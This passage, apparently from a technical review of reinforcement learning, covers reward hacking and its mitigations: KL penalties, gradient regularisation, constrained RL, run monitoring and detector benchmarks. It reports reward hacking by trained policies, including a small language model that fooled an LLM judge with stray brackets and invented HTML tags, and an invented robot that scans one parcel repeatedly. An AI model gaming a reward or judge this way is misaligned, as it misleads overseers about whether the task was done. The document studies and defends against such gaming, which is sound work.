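In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check whether an answer is correct, so there is no reward model to exploit. Several groups therefore removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Ackermann and colleagues list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that dropped it, and the Kimi team among those that kept it to stabilise training.

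In a direct comparison, two small Qwen models learned to solve school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard dataset. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model compared the answer with the correct one and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
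|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty brought no improvement and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without a penalty. The larger model had only one run per setting, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The smaller model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, so the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, depending on whether the check can be fooled. This judge was fooled even though it could see the correct answer.

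A rule can also reward the wrong thing. In these experiments, the rule rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and models trained without a penalty optimized too heavily for format. In another run, on harder problems from the MATH dataset, accuracy rose for 250 steps and then declined on most difficulty levels. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as reward hacking through a focus on easy questions. The decline looks at least as much like ordinary overfitting, since the rule still rewarded correct answers.

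#### Whether on-policy learning stays close by itself

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers another reason to drop the penalty, because on-policy learning tends to stay close to its starting point without it. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose every answer earns either 1 or 0. Of all the policies that always earn 1, the closest to the reference in KL divergence is the reference restricted to its own passing answers. That divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the original pass rate. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has to move only 1.4 nats to solve it every time, and one that solves it 1% of the time has to move 4.6. A policy gradient learner reinforces answers from its own samples, so it tends to end up with answers that were already likely.

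In real training, the policy drifts further than this minimum. The softmax update raises the probability of common passing answers faster than that of rare ones, so the policy concentrates on fewer answers even among those that earn the same reward. Gao and colleagues also saw drift keep growing throughout the runs they trained without a penalty.

More importantly, the calculation treats all answers that pass the check alike. If the starting model sometimes produces an answer that fools the judge, the closest policy that always passes will keep producing it. Staying close in this sense can help a model retain its other skills, but it does not protect against exploits the starting model can already produce.

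### Alternatives to a uniform KL penalty

Several newer methods are meant to prevent reward hacking while hindering progress less. Depending on the method, the warning sign is a steep reward, disagreement between reward models, or a proxy that could be wrong in many ways at once.

#### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient itself:

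$$J_R(\theta)-\frac{c}{2}\,\bigl\|\nabla J_R(\theta)\bigr\|^2$$

One argument for penalising the gradient is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If adding an odd pair of brackets gives a wrong answer a top score, two nearly identical answers get very different rewards, and at least one of those rewards must be wrong. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes in the weights make little difference to the reward. The policy can then move any distance from the reference policy.

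The method computes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights and estimates the penalty's effect from the difference between the two. In one setup, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The method beat the KL penalty in every comparison. In instruction following, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of its comparisons, up from 52.8% with the KL penalty. With a language model as the judge, the larger model scored 67.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty, and the smaller one scored 41.0%, compared with 24.2%. The method also helped with rule-based rewards, where the KL penalty did not. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method, which made the comparison fair, but all the models were small and no other group has yet confirmed the results.

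The theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which don't describe text very well. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour an exploit on a flat peak, as in the three-action example. A policy that always uses the exploit gets a reward of 2, and its gradient is zero, just as it is for a policy that always does the job. The gradient grows large as the policy moves towards the exploit, but it grows just as large when the policy first moves from idling to doing the job. The car that brakes on the ramp may be a similar case, because it gets reward reliably by stopping, without depending on any precise detail. Gradient regularisation looks more promising against outputs that confuse a judge than against a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

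#### Resetting the reference

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but occasionally replaces the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If training converges before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/b}$, so $i$ rounds with weight $b$ lead to the same policy as one round with weight $b/i$. In the three-action example, one round at $b=1$ gives a true return of 0.16, but three rounds give −0.29.

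Ackermann and colleagues got much better results than this suggests when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and evaluated the summaries with a larger reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no fixed penalty weight matched. Two of the other three models also improved, and the strongest stayed at about 82%. They attribute the gains to training past the point where reward levels off, which moves the policy to a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate, before the next round begins. Resets may therefore help for a reason unrelated to drift, and they do remove the fixed point from which the penalty measured drift.

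#### Penalising only suspicious outputs

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues for training image generators, applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of outputs. It penalises the images that the proxy reward ranks much higher within a batch than two other reward models do, because the proxy's scores for those images are suspect. GARDO also resets the reference policy when the trained policy drifts from it past a threshold, and it gives extra reward to good images that differ from the others in their group.

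The three-action example shows why a gate is attractive. When the penalty applies to every action with a weight of 1, the best policy has a true return of 0.16. If the same penalty applies only to the exploit, the best policy can stop idling and does the job 99% of the time, for a true return of 0.98. This assumes that the gate catches the exploit and nothing else.

He et al. trained a model on two proxies, one that checks whether text in the image is legible and one that checks whether the image has the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, provides an independent measure of quality.

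| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Object proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. But the ordinary KL penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score than GARDO on both tasks, and on the object task GARDO scored below the original model. By this measure, GARDO reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Two of the other quality scores that He and colleagues report are weaker evidence because they come from the same reward models that control the gate. The gate also can't detect an image that all three reward models wrongly score highly.

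#### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues but don't trust the proxy to be the right member of its class. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. In the earlier units, the policy maximises

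$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The important difference from the earlier bound is the $-g^2$ term. Any increase in proxy return requires some change in the occupancy measure, and this objective penalizes only the change beyond the minimum that a given gain requires. In the three-action example, the best policy under this objective does the job 83% of the time and earns a true return of 0.67, slightly more than the 0.62 earned under Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

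If the reference policy never visits some state, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the worst case is unlimited. The method therefore keeps the policy out of such states. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and fuel use. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

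Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves higher worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty in five environments, with higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it optimises worst-case returns.

Both approaches need a value for $r$, and overestimating it is dangerous. In the three-action example, the correct value is 0.61. If the designer assumes 0.97, the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues becomes so weak that the best policy uses the exploit every time. A designer can estimate $r$ by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but a rare exploit may not appear in the sample. In this example, proxy and true reward agree perfectly when the exploit is absent, so the estimate from such a sample would be 1.

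## Adding explicit limits on unwanted behaviour

Unlike a reference penalty, a cost limit can target one harmful behaviour and leave the policy free to change in other ways, if the designer can specify and measure that behaviour.

In a constrained decision problem, the environment returns a cost at each step as well as a reward, for example 1 whenever the cart reverses. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected sum of costs over an episode. The learner then has to solve

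$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

With $d=40$, the cart may reverse 40 times per episode on average. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

A learner that gains reward by incurring cost will incur as much as the limit allows. In the three-action example, if the exploit has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, the policy with the highest allowed proxy return uses the exploit 5% of the time and does the job otherwise. Its proxy return is 1.05 and its true return is 0.90.

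The limit also applies only to the average across episodes, so a cart that never reverses in nine episodes and reverses 400 times in the tenth still meets it. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a standard constrained version of PPO on a task where a simulated car has to reach a target. Only 20.8% of episodes exceeded the cost limit, but most of these violations were severe, with 13.2% of all episodes exceeding four times the limit.

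A limit of zero is stricter. Because costs can't be negative, their average is zero only if violations practically never happen. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the limit to zero for this reason when it compared ten established constrained learners.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach turns the limit into a price. The learner maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. The designer chooses $d$, and the algorithm searches for the price that makes the policy respect it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a version built on PPO. Each round has four steps:

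1. The agent runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. Two critics estimate separate advantages, $A_R$ for reward and $A_C$ for cost. Keeping them separate means that neither critic has to relearn its values whenever the price changes.
3. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantage $(A_R-\lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. The division stops a high price from causing a very large step.
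4. The algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+K_I\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

The Lagrange multiplier increases while $J_C$ is above the limit and decreases while it is below. If the limit is zero, this rule can never lower the multiplier, because $J_C$ is never negative.

In the three-action example, the exploit yields $2-\lambda$ and the job yields 1. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy always uses the exploit, and if it is above 1, the best policy always does the job. At $\lambda = 1$ the two actions tie, so a fixed multiplier can't hold the policy's use of the exploit at 5%. The multiplier has to keep adjusting, rising when the policy uses the exploit more often than that and falling when it uses it less.

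### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the limit is 25 collisions per episode, $K_I$ is 0.01, and the agent collides 100 times per episode for 20 updates. The penalty per collision rises by 0.75 at each update, from zero to 15. If the agent then stops colliding, the penalty falls by 0.25 per update and takes 60 updates to return to zero. During that time, the agent may avoid good routes because they carry a small risk of collision. Once the penalty is low enough, collisions become worthwhile again and the cycle can repeat.

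A simple model shows the same behaviour. Let $g$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and $u$ the amount by which the price exceeds the value that would keep the cost steady. If a price that is too high lowers the cost at rate $k$, then

$$\dot g=-k\,u,\qquad \dot u=K_I\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot g=-k\,K_I\,g$$

This is the equation of an undamped spring. The cost swings above and below the limit with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{kK_I}$, and the penalty weight follows a quarter of a cycle behind. The weight therefore peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, when the agent no longer needs such a strong penalty. Real learners have some damping, so the swings may die out.

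Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The price accumulates past violations, as the integral part of a PID controller does, and they added the two missing parts:

$$\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,(J_C-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,(J_C-J_{C,prev})_+\bigr)$$

Here $I$ is the accumulated violation, which can't fall below zero. The $K_P$ term responds immediately to the current violation. In the spring model, it adds $-kK_P\dot g$ to the right-hand side, which acts as friction. The $K_D$ term raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, even before the cost reaches the limit.

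The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Increasing $K_I$ alone made the oscillations shorter and smaller, but at high values the penalty weight jumped between extremes and return fell. In four runs per setting, adding the $K_P$ term reduced total violations over a wide range of $K_I$ and kept return high.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that starting the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for breaking a limit, too low permits violations during learning, while starting it too high slows learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter, which would block a dangerous action before it reached the motors. A physical robot may need such a filter during and after training.

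### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) adds the cost limit to TRPO's update. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of return, $\mathbf{b}$ the gradient of cost and $H$ the curvature of the KL divergence. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, CPO chooses the change in weights $\Delta$ that solves

$$\max_\Delta\ \mathbf{g}^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_{old})+\mathbf{b}^\top\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$$

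If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, a CPO step may raise the predicted cost by at most 5. If the cost is 30, the step has to lower it by at least 5. As in TRPO, a line search then checks the proposed step. CPO recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update, so it has no accumulated penalty weight that could lag behind.

The prediction is only accurate for small steps, and sampling noise affects both the gradients and the measured cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that if each update solves its constrained problem exactly, the cost afterwards is at most

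$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the possible excess is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound tells us nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07.

### Return and violations on control tasks

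*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with seven constrained learners on eight simulated tasks, each at three difficulty levels. Most of the constrained learners were policy gradient methods built on PPO. Each learner ran with ten seeds and 500 million steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. The table shows return followed by cost on three tasks at the easiest level. In the first two, a small robot drives to goals or pushes a block past hazards. In the third, a humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit of 1.41 metres a second.

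| Learner | Point Goal | Point Push | Humanoid Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| PPO, fixed price of 1 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 2,221 / 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 34.0 / 24.9 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 2,416 / 14.3 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 228 / 3.1 |

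The second row shows the advantage of learning the penalty weight. A fixed weight of 1 was too high for Point Goal, where the agent gave up reward and stayed below half the limit, and far too low for Point Push. PPO-Lagrangian, which learns the weight, was under or very close to the limit on all three tasks.

FOCOPS, which combines a cost limit with a trust region, matched PPO's return on Point Push at about a ninth of the cost, but it barely learned to move the humanoid. No learner was best in all 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of them, more than any other learner, but had the highest return among the safe learners in only two.

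A policy can also meet the limit by doing almost nothing. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk without using four of its feet, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 and a return of 0.0. This qualifies as safe under the benchmark's definition, so the 96% needs to be read together with the returns.

Ordinary PPO settings can matter more than the way a learner handles cost. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push rose from 25 to 81 in shorter runs with three seeds, while its cost stayed at about 25. Unconstrained PPO, with the limit at 0.3, had a return of only 64.5. Since a cost limit can't raise the best achievable return, PPO was evidently far from the best policy. The gap between a constrained learner and PPO is therefore a poor estimate of how much return is lost to the safety constraint.

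CRAX didn't include CPO, but *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark with similar tasks, using five seeds and the same limit of 25. The table again shows return followed by cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
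| Point Goal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Car Goal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car Button | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

CPO stayed well under the limit on these two running tasks but exceeded it on the three navigation tasks, so despite its added complexity it wasn't reliably safer than PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO, the developers' own method, temporarily raises the Lagrange multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit. This works much like the $K_P$ term, except that the increase is smaller where the cost changes steeply with the policy's weights. CSPO met the limit on all five tasks.

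I would be careful with the PID column. Its returns of about 6 on the two goal tasks are hard to reconcile with the original results or with CRAX, where the PID version did as well as PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal. Poorly chosen values for the three coefficients seem a likely cause.

Final costs also leave out violations during training, so they are the wrong measure when such a violation could break something. Of the constrained learners whose training costs Tomilin and colleagues analysed in CRAX, all except FOCOPS broke the humanoid's speed limit at some point and met it by the end. PID control reduced these violations compared with PPO-Lagrangian. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Lagrangian learners spent long periods over the cost limit and that CPO's cost stayed close to or above it.

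Another useful measure is the share of episodes that exceed the limit, which *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports for a similar car task. An off-policy learner had a return of 30.71 and exceeded the limit in 6.56% of episodes. The paper's own on-policy method had a return of 28.61, about 7% lower, and exceeded the limit in 0.48% of episodes, almost 14 times less often.

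### An exploit that isn't on the list

The benchmarks measure how well a learner satisfies a predefined constraint. Reward hacking adds the problem that the constraint may not cover the exploit.

In the three-action example, a fixed penalty above 1 makes the job better than the exploit. Suppose there is also a second exploit, with a proxy reward of 1.8 and a true reward of −1, that the designer hasn't thought of. The penalty doesn't apply to it, so it is now the best action under the penalised reward. If its probability is 0.001 when the policy has settled on the job, exact softmax updates take about 625 units of training time to shift to it, or 6,250 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The measured cost stays near zero throughout. An engineer who watches only proxy return and cost would see a policy that improves and stays within its limit, while true return falls from 1 to −1.

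### The cleaning gridworld

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test in which the costs cover every exploit. A robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units of dirt the robot delivers to the bin.

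Osei first ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts, for 40 steps each. She then trained two agents on one fixed layout, one with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. The robot incurs one unit of cost each time it covers dirt, and another if the episode ends while it is still carrying some.

| Policy | Final sensor reading | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
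| Hand-coded, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor reward | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty | 23 | 2 |

The sensor's readings barely differ between the two hand-coded policies. The agent trained on the sensor reward covered dirt twice and delivered none, while the penalised agent never covered any and delivered two of the four units.

The costs satisfy an exact identity. Over a whole episode,

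$$\text{gain in sensor reading}=\text{units delivered}+\text{cost}$$

Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds 1 to the left-hand side. The robot must have delivered it, covered it or kept it, and each of these adds 1 to the right-hand side. If the robot's cost were capped at $K$ units per episode, deliveries could never fall more than $K$ short of the sensor gain in any episode. Osei proves this but didn't train an agent with such a cap.

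Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The penalised agent never covered dirt but had a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode carrying a unit. Yet the paper describes its policy as free of abandonment. For the other agent, the paper reports a sensor gain of 2, but the reading rose from 20 to 23, a gain of 3.

The discount factor of 0.95 may have weakened the penalty for keeping dirt. Picking up a unit earns 1 immediately, while a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later is discounted to 0.98. The robot can therefore do slightly better by picking up a unit early and never delivering it than by leaving it on the floor. The network's inputs also don't include the time step, so it can't act differently when the episode is about to end.

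The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the agent's deliveries then fell back towards those of the unpenalised agent. This suggests the penalty alone wasn't enough to teach the robot to deliver dirt. Training one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations would have separated the two effects. The results also come from a DQN, a value-based method, so they are not evidence about how policy gradient methods respond to such a penalty.

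### Whether a list of costs is easier to write than a reward

An obvious objection to cost limits is that they replace the need for a perfect reward with the need for a complete list of everything the agent must not do. For example, in Osei's identity, subtracting the cost from the sensor gain leaves only the units delivered, which is the true reward. Anyone who could write down the full cost function could therefore have written down the true reward.

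The argument for constraints is that some limits are much easier to state than goals. *Constrained Policy Optimization* opens with this argument, and Tomilin and colleagues repeat it for safety-critical tasks. A designer can easily tell a humanoid to stay below 1.41 metres a second. To get the same result from a reward alone, the designer has to decide how many metres of progress would justify a moment of speeding. The right penalty for speeding also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the penalty must rise tenfold too, but the speed limit stays the same.

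I think both sides are right about different kinds of flaw. In Pan and colleagues' terms, a cost limit deals well with misweighting, because the designer already knows which quantities matter and the algorithm can find the weight. It does little about a wrong ontology or scope, because a designer who never thinks about the cars waiting on the ramp won't write a limit for them.

The cost is also a measurement, and an agent can exploit it like any other. For example, a limit on the total cost per episode favours short episodes. A robot that averages one collision every ten steps reaches a limit of 25 after 250 steps, but it stays within the limit if it falls over and ends the episode after 240. The robot may learn to do this if it loses little reward by falling. The handwritten scripts from the reward check should therefore include one that keeps the cost low without behaving well.

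## Reading a training run and deciding when to stop

True return can fall even while step limits, reference penalties and cost limits all hold, so somebody has to watch the run and decide when to end it.

### What to log

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that reward scores and training losses didn't show whether PPO was training a language model properly. Three other quantities were more informative: KL divergence from the reference policy, the length of the answers, and perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. A fuller list, which also suits control tasks, is:

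- **Withheld performance:** the policy's score on a fixed set of test episodes, by a measure that the agent never trains on.
- **KL from the reference policy:** the total drift. The KL of each update from the previous policy belongs on a separate plot.
- **Entropy:** both its average and how much the action probabilities differ between states.
- **Probability ratios:** the share outside the clipping limits, and how far outside they are.
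- **Feature rank:** for the policy network, together with the number of dead neurons.
- **Episode length:** for a language model, the length of its answers.
- **Recorded behaviour:** a random sample of episodes, plus the ones with the highest proxy return.

The withheld measure has to be precise enough to reveal a drop. If scores vary between episodes with standard deviation $s$, a drop of $\delta$ between two checks equals two standard errors when each check uses

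$$n=\frac{8s^2}{\delta^2}$$

episodes. For a robot that delivers parcels with $s=2$, noticing a loss of half a parcel per episode takes 128 episodes at each check. Recordings need numbers too. If 1% of episodes contain an exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

Alarm levels are easier to respect if the engineer sets them before the run. For language models, *What Broke & Why* suggests starting with alarms for entropy that stays below 0.10 for about ten steps and for KL above about 0.5. It reports that such signals change 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve does. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) instead uses a relative threshold, flagging a GRPO run that has lost half its entropy between steps 10 and 150. That threshold was calibrated on Qwen models, and the paper doesn't claim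 that it carries over to others.

A KL threshold also means little without its unit, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. The normal range depends on the algorithm too. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO had a logged KL between 0.03 and 0.37 and clipped 40% to 64% of its ratios. TRPO's KL stayed below 0.01, so an alarm set at 0.02 would have sounded throughout the PPO runs and never for TRPO. The same logs record entropy with a minus sign, as many libraries do, so a rise in the logged value from −71.8 to −55.1 meant that entropy was falling.

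*Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds checks on the critic. If the critic's predictions explain almost none of the variation in returns, the advantages are mostly noise. If its loss explodes, the cause may be a bug in how the code handles the ends of episodes.

### Telling four kinds of run apart

| Signal | Real improvement | Early settling | Collapse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return | Rises | Flat, below what the task allows | Falls and stays low | Rises, sometimes in a jump |
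| Withheld performance | Rises | Flat | Falls | Stalls or falls |
| Entropy | Falls gradually | Near zero early on | Near zero, or high and identical in every state | No fixed pattern |
| KL from reference | Grows | Stops growing | Often jumps | Grows, sometimes in a jump |
| Ratios | Mostly near the limits | Almost all inside | Far outside around the collapse, then back inside | No fixed pattern |
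| Feature rank | Steady | Usually steady | Can fall to a very low value | Usually steady |
| Episode length | Changes as the task would suggest | Flat | Often returns to that of an untrained policy | May change for no obvious reason |
| Recorded behaviour | Does the task better | Repeats one mediocre approach | Hardly responds to the state | Earns reward in an unintended way |

The reward curve alone doesn't show whether a policy is really improving or hacking the reward, or whether it has finished learning or settled too early. The curve may also flatten just before an exploit takes over, as in the three-action example.

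Collapse shows on the reward curve, but by then the network may be unable to recover. Late checks of the ratios can also mislead. Moalla and colleagues found that the ratios returned to the clipping range after a collapse because the collapsed policy had almost stopped changing. On Atari, the ratios went furthest out of range when feature rank was in single digits, so a rank falling towards ten is a reason to act while returns are still good.

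### An invented run with four decisions

In this invented example, a warehouse robot earns 1 point whenever the packing station scans a parcel, and the designer wants it to deliver as many different parcels as possible. The engineer starts from an older controller, trains it with PPO, and regularly measures the average number of different parcels delivered per episode over 50 test episodes. The standard deviation across episodes is 2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.3.

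| Measurement | 5 million steps | 20 million | 40 million | 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per episode (proxy) | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Different parcels delivered | 6.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| KL from the older controller, nats per action | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Entropy, nats | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ratios outside the clip | 15% | 3% | 35% | 12% |
| Feature rank | 90 | 85 | 14 | 70 |
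| Episode length, at most 1,000 | 720 | 960 | 970 | 1,000 |

**At 5 million steps, continue.** Scans and deliveries have risen together, and nearly every scan is of a new parcel.

**At 20 million steps, the engineer tests whether the policy has settled too early.** Both returns have been flat for six million steps and entropy is very low. The engineer resumes training from the 10-million-step checkpoint, when entropy was still 0.6, with a larger entropy bonus. The new branch finds a shorter aisle and delivers 10.4 parcels by 20 million steps. This shows that the first policy settled too early, so the engineer keeps the new branch. If several such branches had also levelled off at 9 parcels, the engineer could have concluded that the first policy had probably finished learning.

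At 40 million steps, returns are still rising, but feature rank has fallen sharply and a third of the probability ratios are outside the clip range. The engineer returns to 32 million steps, when the rank was 60, and cuts the passes over each batch from ten to four so that the policy changes less on each batch. This discards 8 million steps, about two hours in a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second, but waiting for a visible collapse could lose more.

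This run should stop at 60 million steps. Scans have jumped, while deliveries have fallen from 12.5 to 7.4 since the check two million steps earlier. That drop is about 13 times the standard error of the difference, too large to be noise. Recordings show the robot carrying one parcel back and forth past the scanner. Entropy, feature rank and episode length all look healthy because the network is learning well, but from the wrong reward.

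The engineer keeps the earlier policy as a candidate and tests it on a second withheld measure. Before any more training, the engineer has to change the reward so that it counts each parcel only once. Resuming with the old reward would probably bring the exploit back sooner than it first appeared, because the saved policy may already use it occasionally.

### Why a trend gives so little warning

Pan and colleagues found their sudden shifts by comparing networks of different sizes, but extrapolation can also fail within a single run. In the three-action example, true return was 0.95 at time 50 and 0.92 at time 80. A straight line through those points gives 0.89 at time 110, but the actual value was −0.9.

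The reason is that the exploit's growth accelerates. Once idling has nearly disappeared, the exploit's probability $p$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

because a likelier exploit gets larger score updates, and the softmax turns each of those into a larger change in probability. Growing from 0.01 to 0.03 takes about 34 units of training time, while growing from 0.03 to 0.5 takes only 20.

Counting how often the policy uses the exploit gives earlier warning than tracking true return. While the exploit's probability $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls by about 2 per unit of time, so a plot of $1/p$ is nearly straight and shows roughly when the exploit will take over. This requires knowing which behaviour to count, and a network that handles many states at once won't follow the formula exactly.

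### Detecting a bad policy without its true return

Pan and colleagues also designed a benchmark, Polynomaly, for cases where nobody can measure true return during the run. A detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true returns and excluded the ambiguous ones. The remaining 74 policies cover five tasks, and 38 of them are problematic.

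The baseline detectors run the unknown policy for 5 episodes in the traffic simulator or 32 in the COVID simulator. At regular intervals, they compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, or Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The anomaly score is the mean or range of these differences over the episode.

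The table shows how often each detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Task and flaw | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
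| Merging traffic, ontology | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontology | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an engineer can't tell from the scores which detector will suit a new task. The samples are also small. The first task has only 21 pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a single pair shifts the result by nearly 5 points.

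Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, so this score is not evidence of skill.

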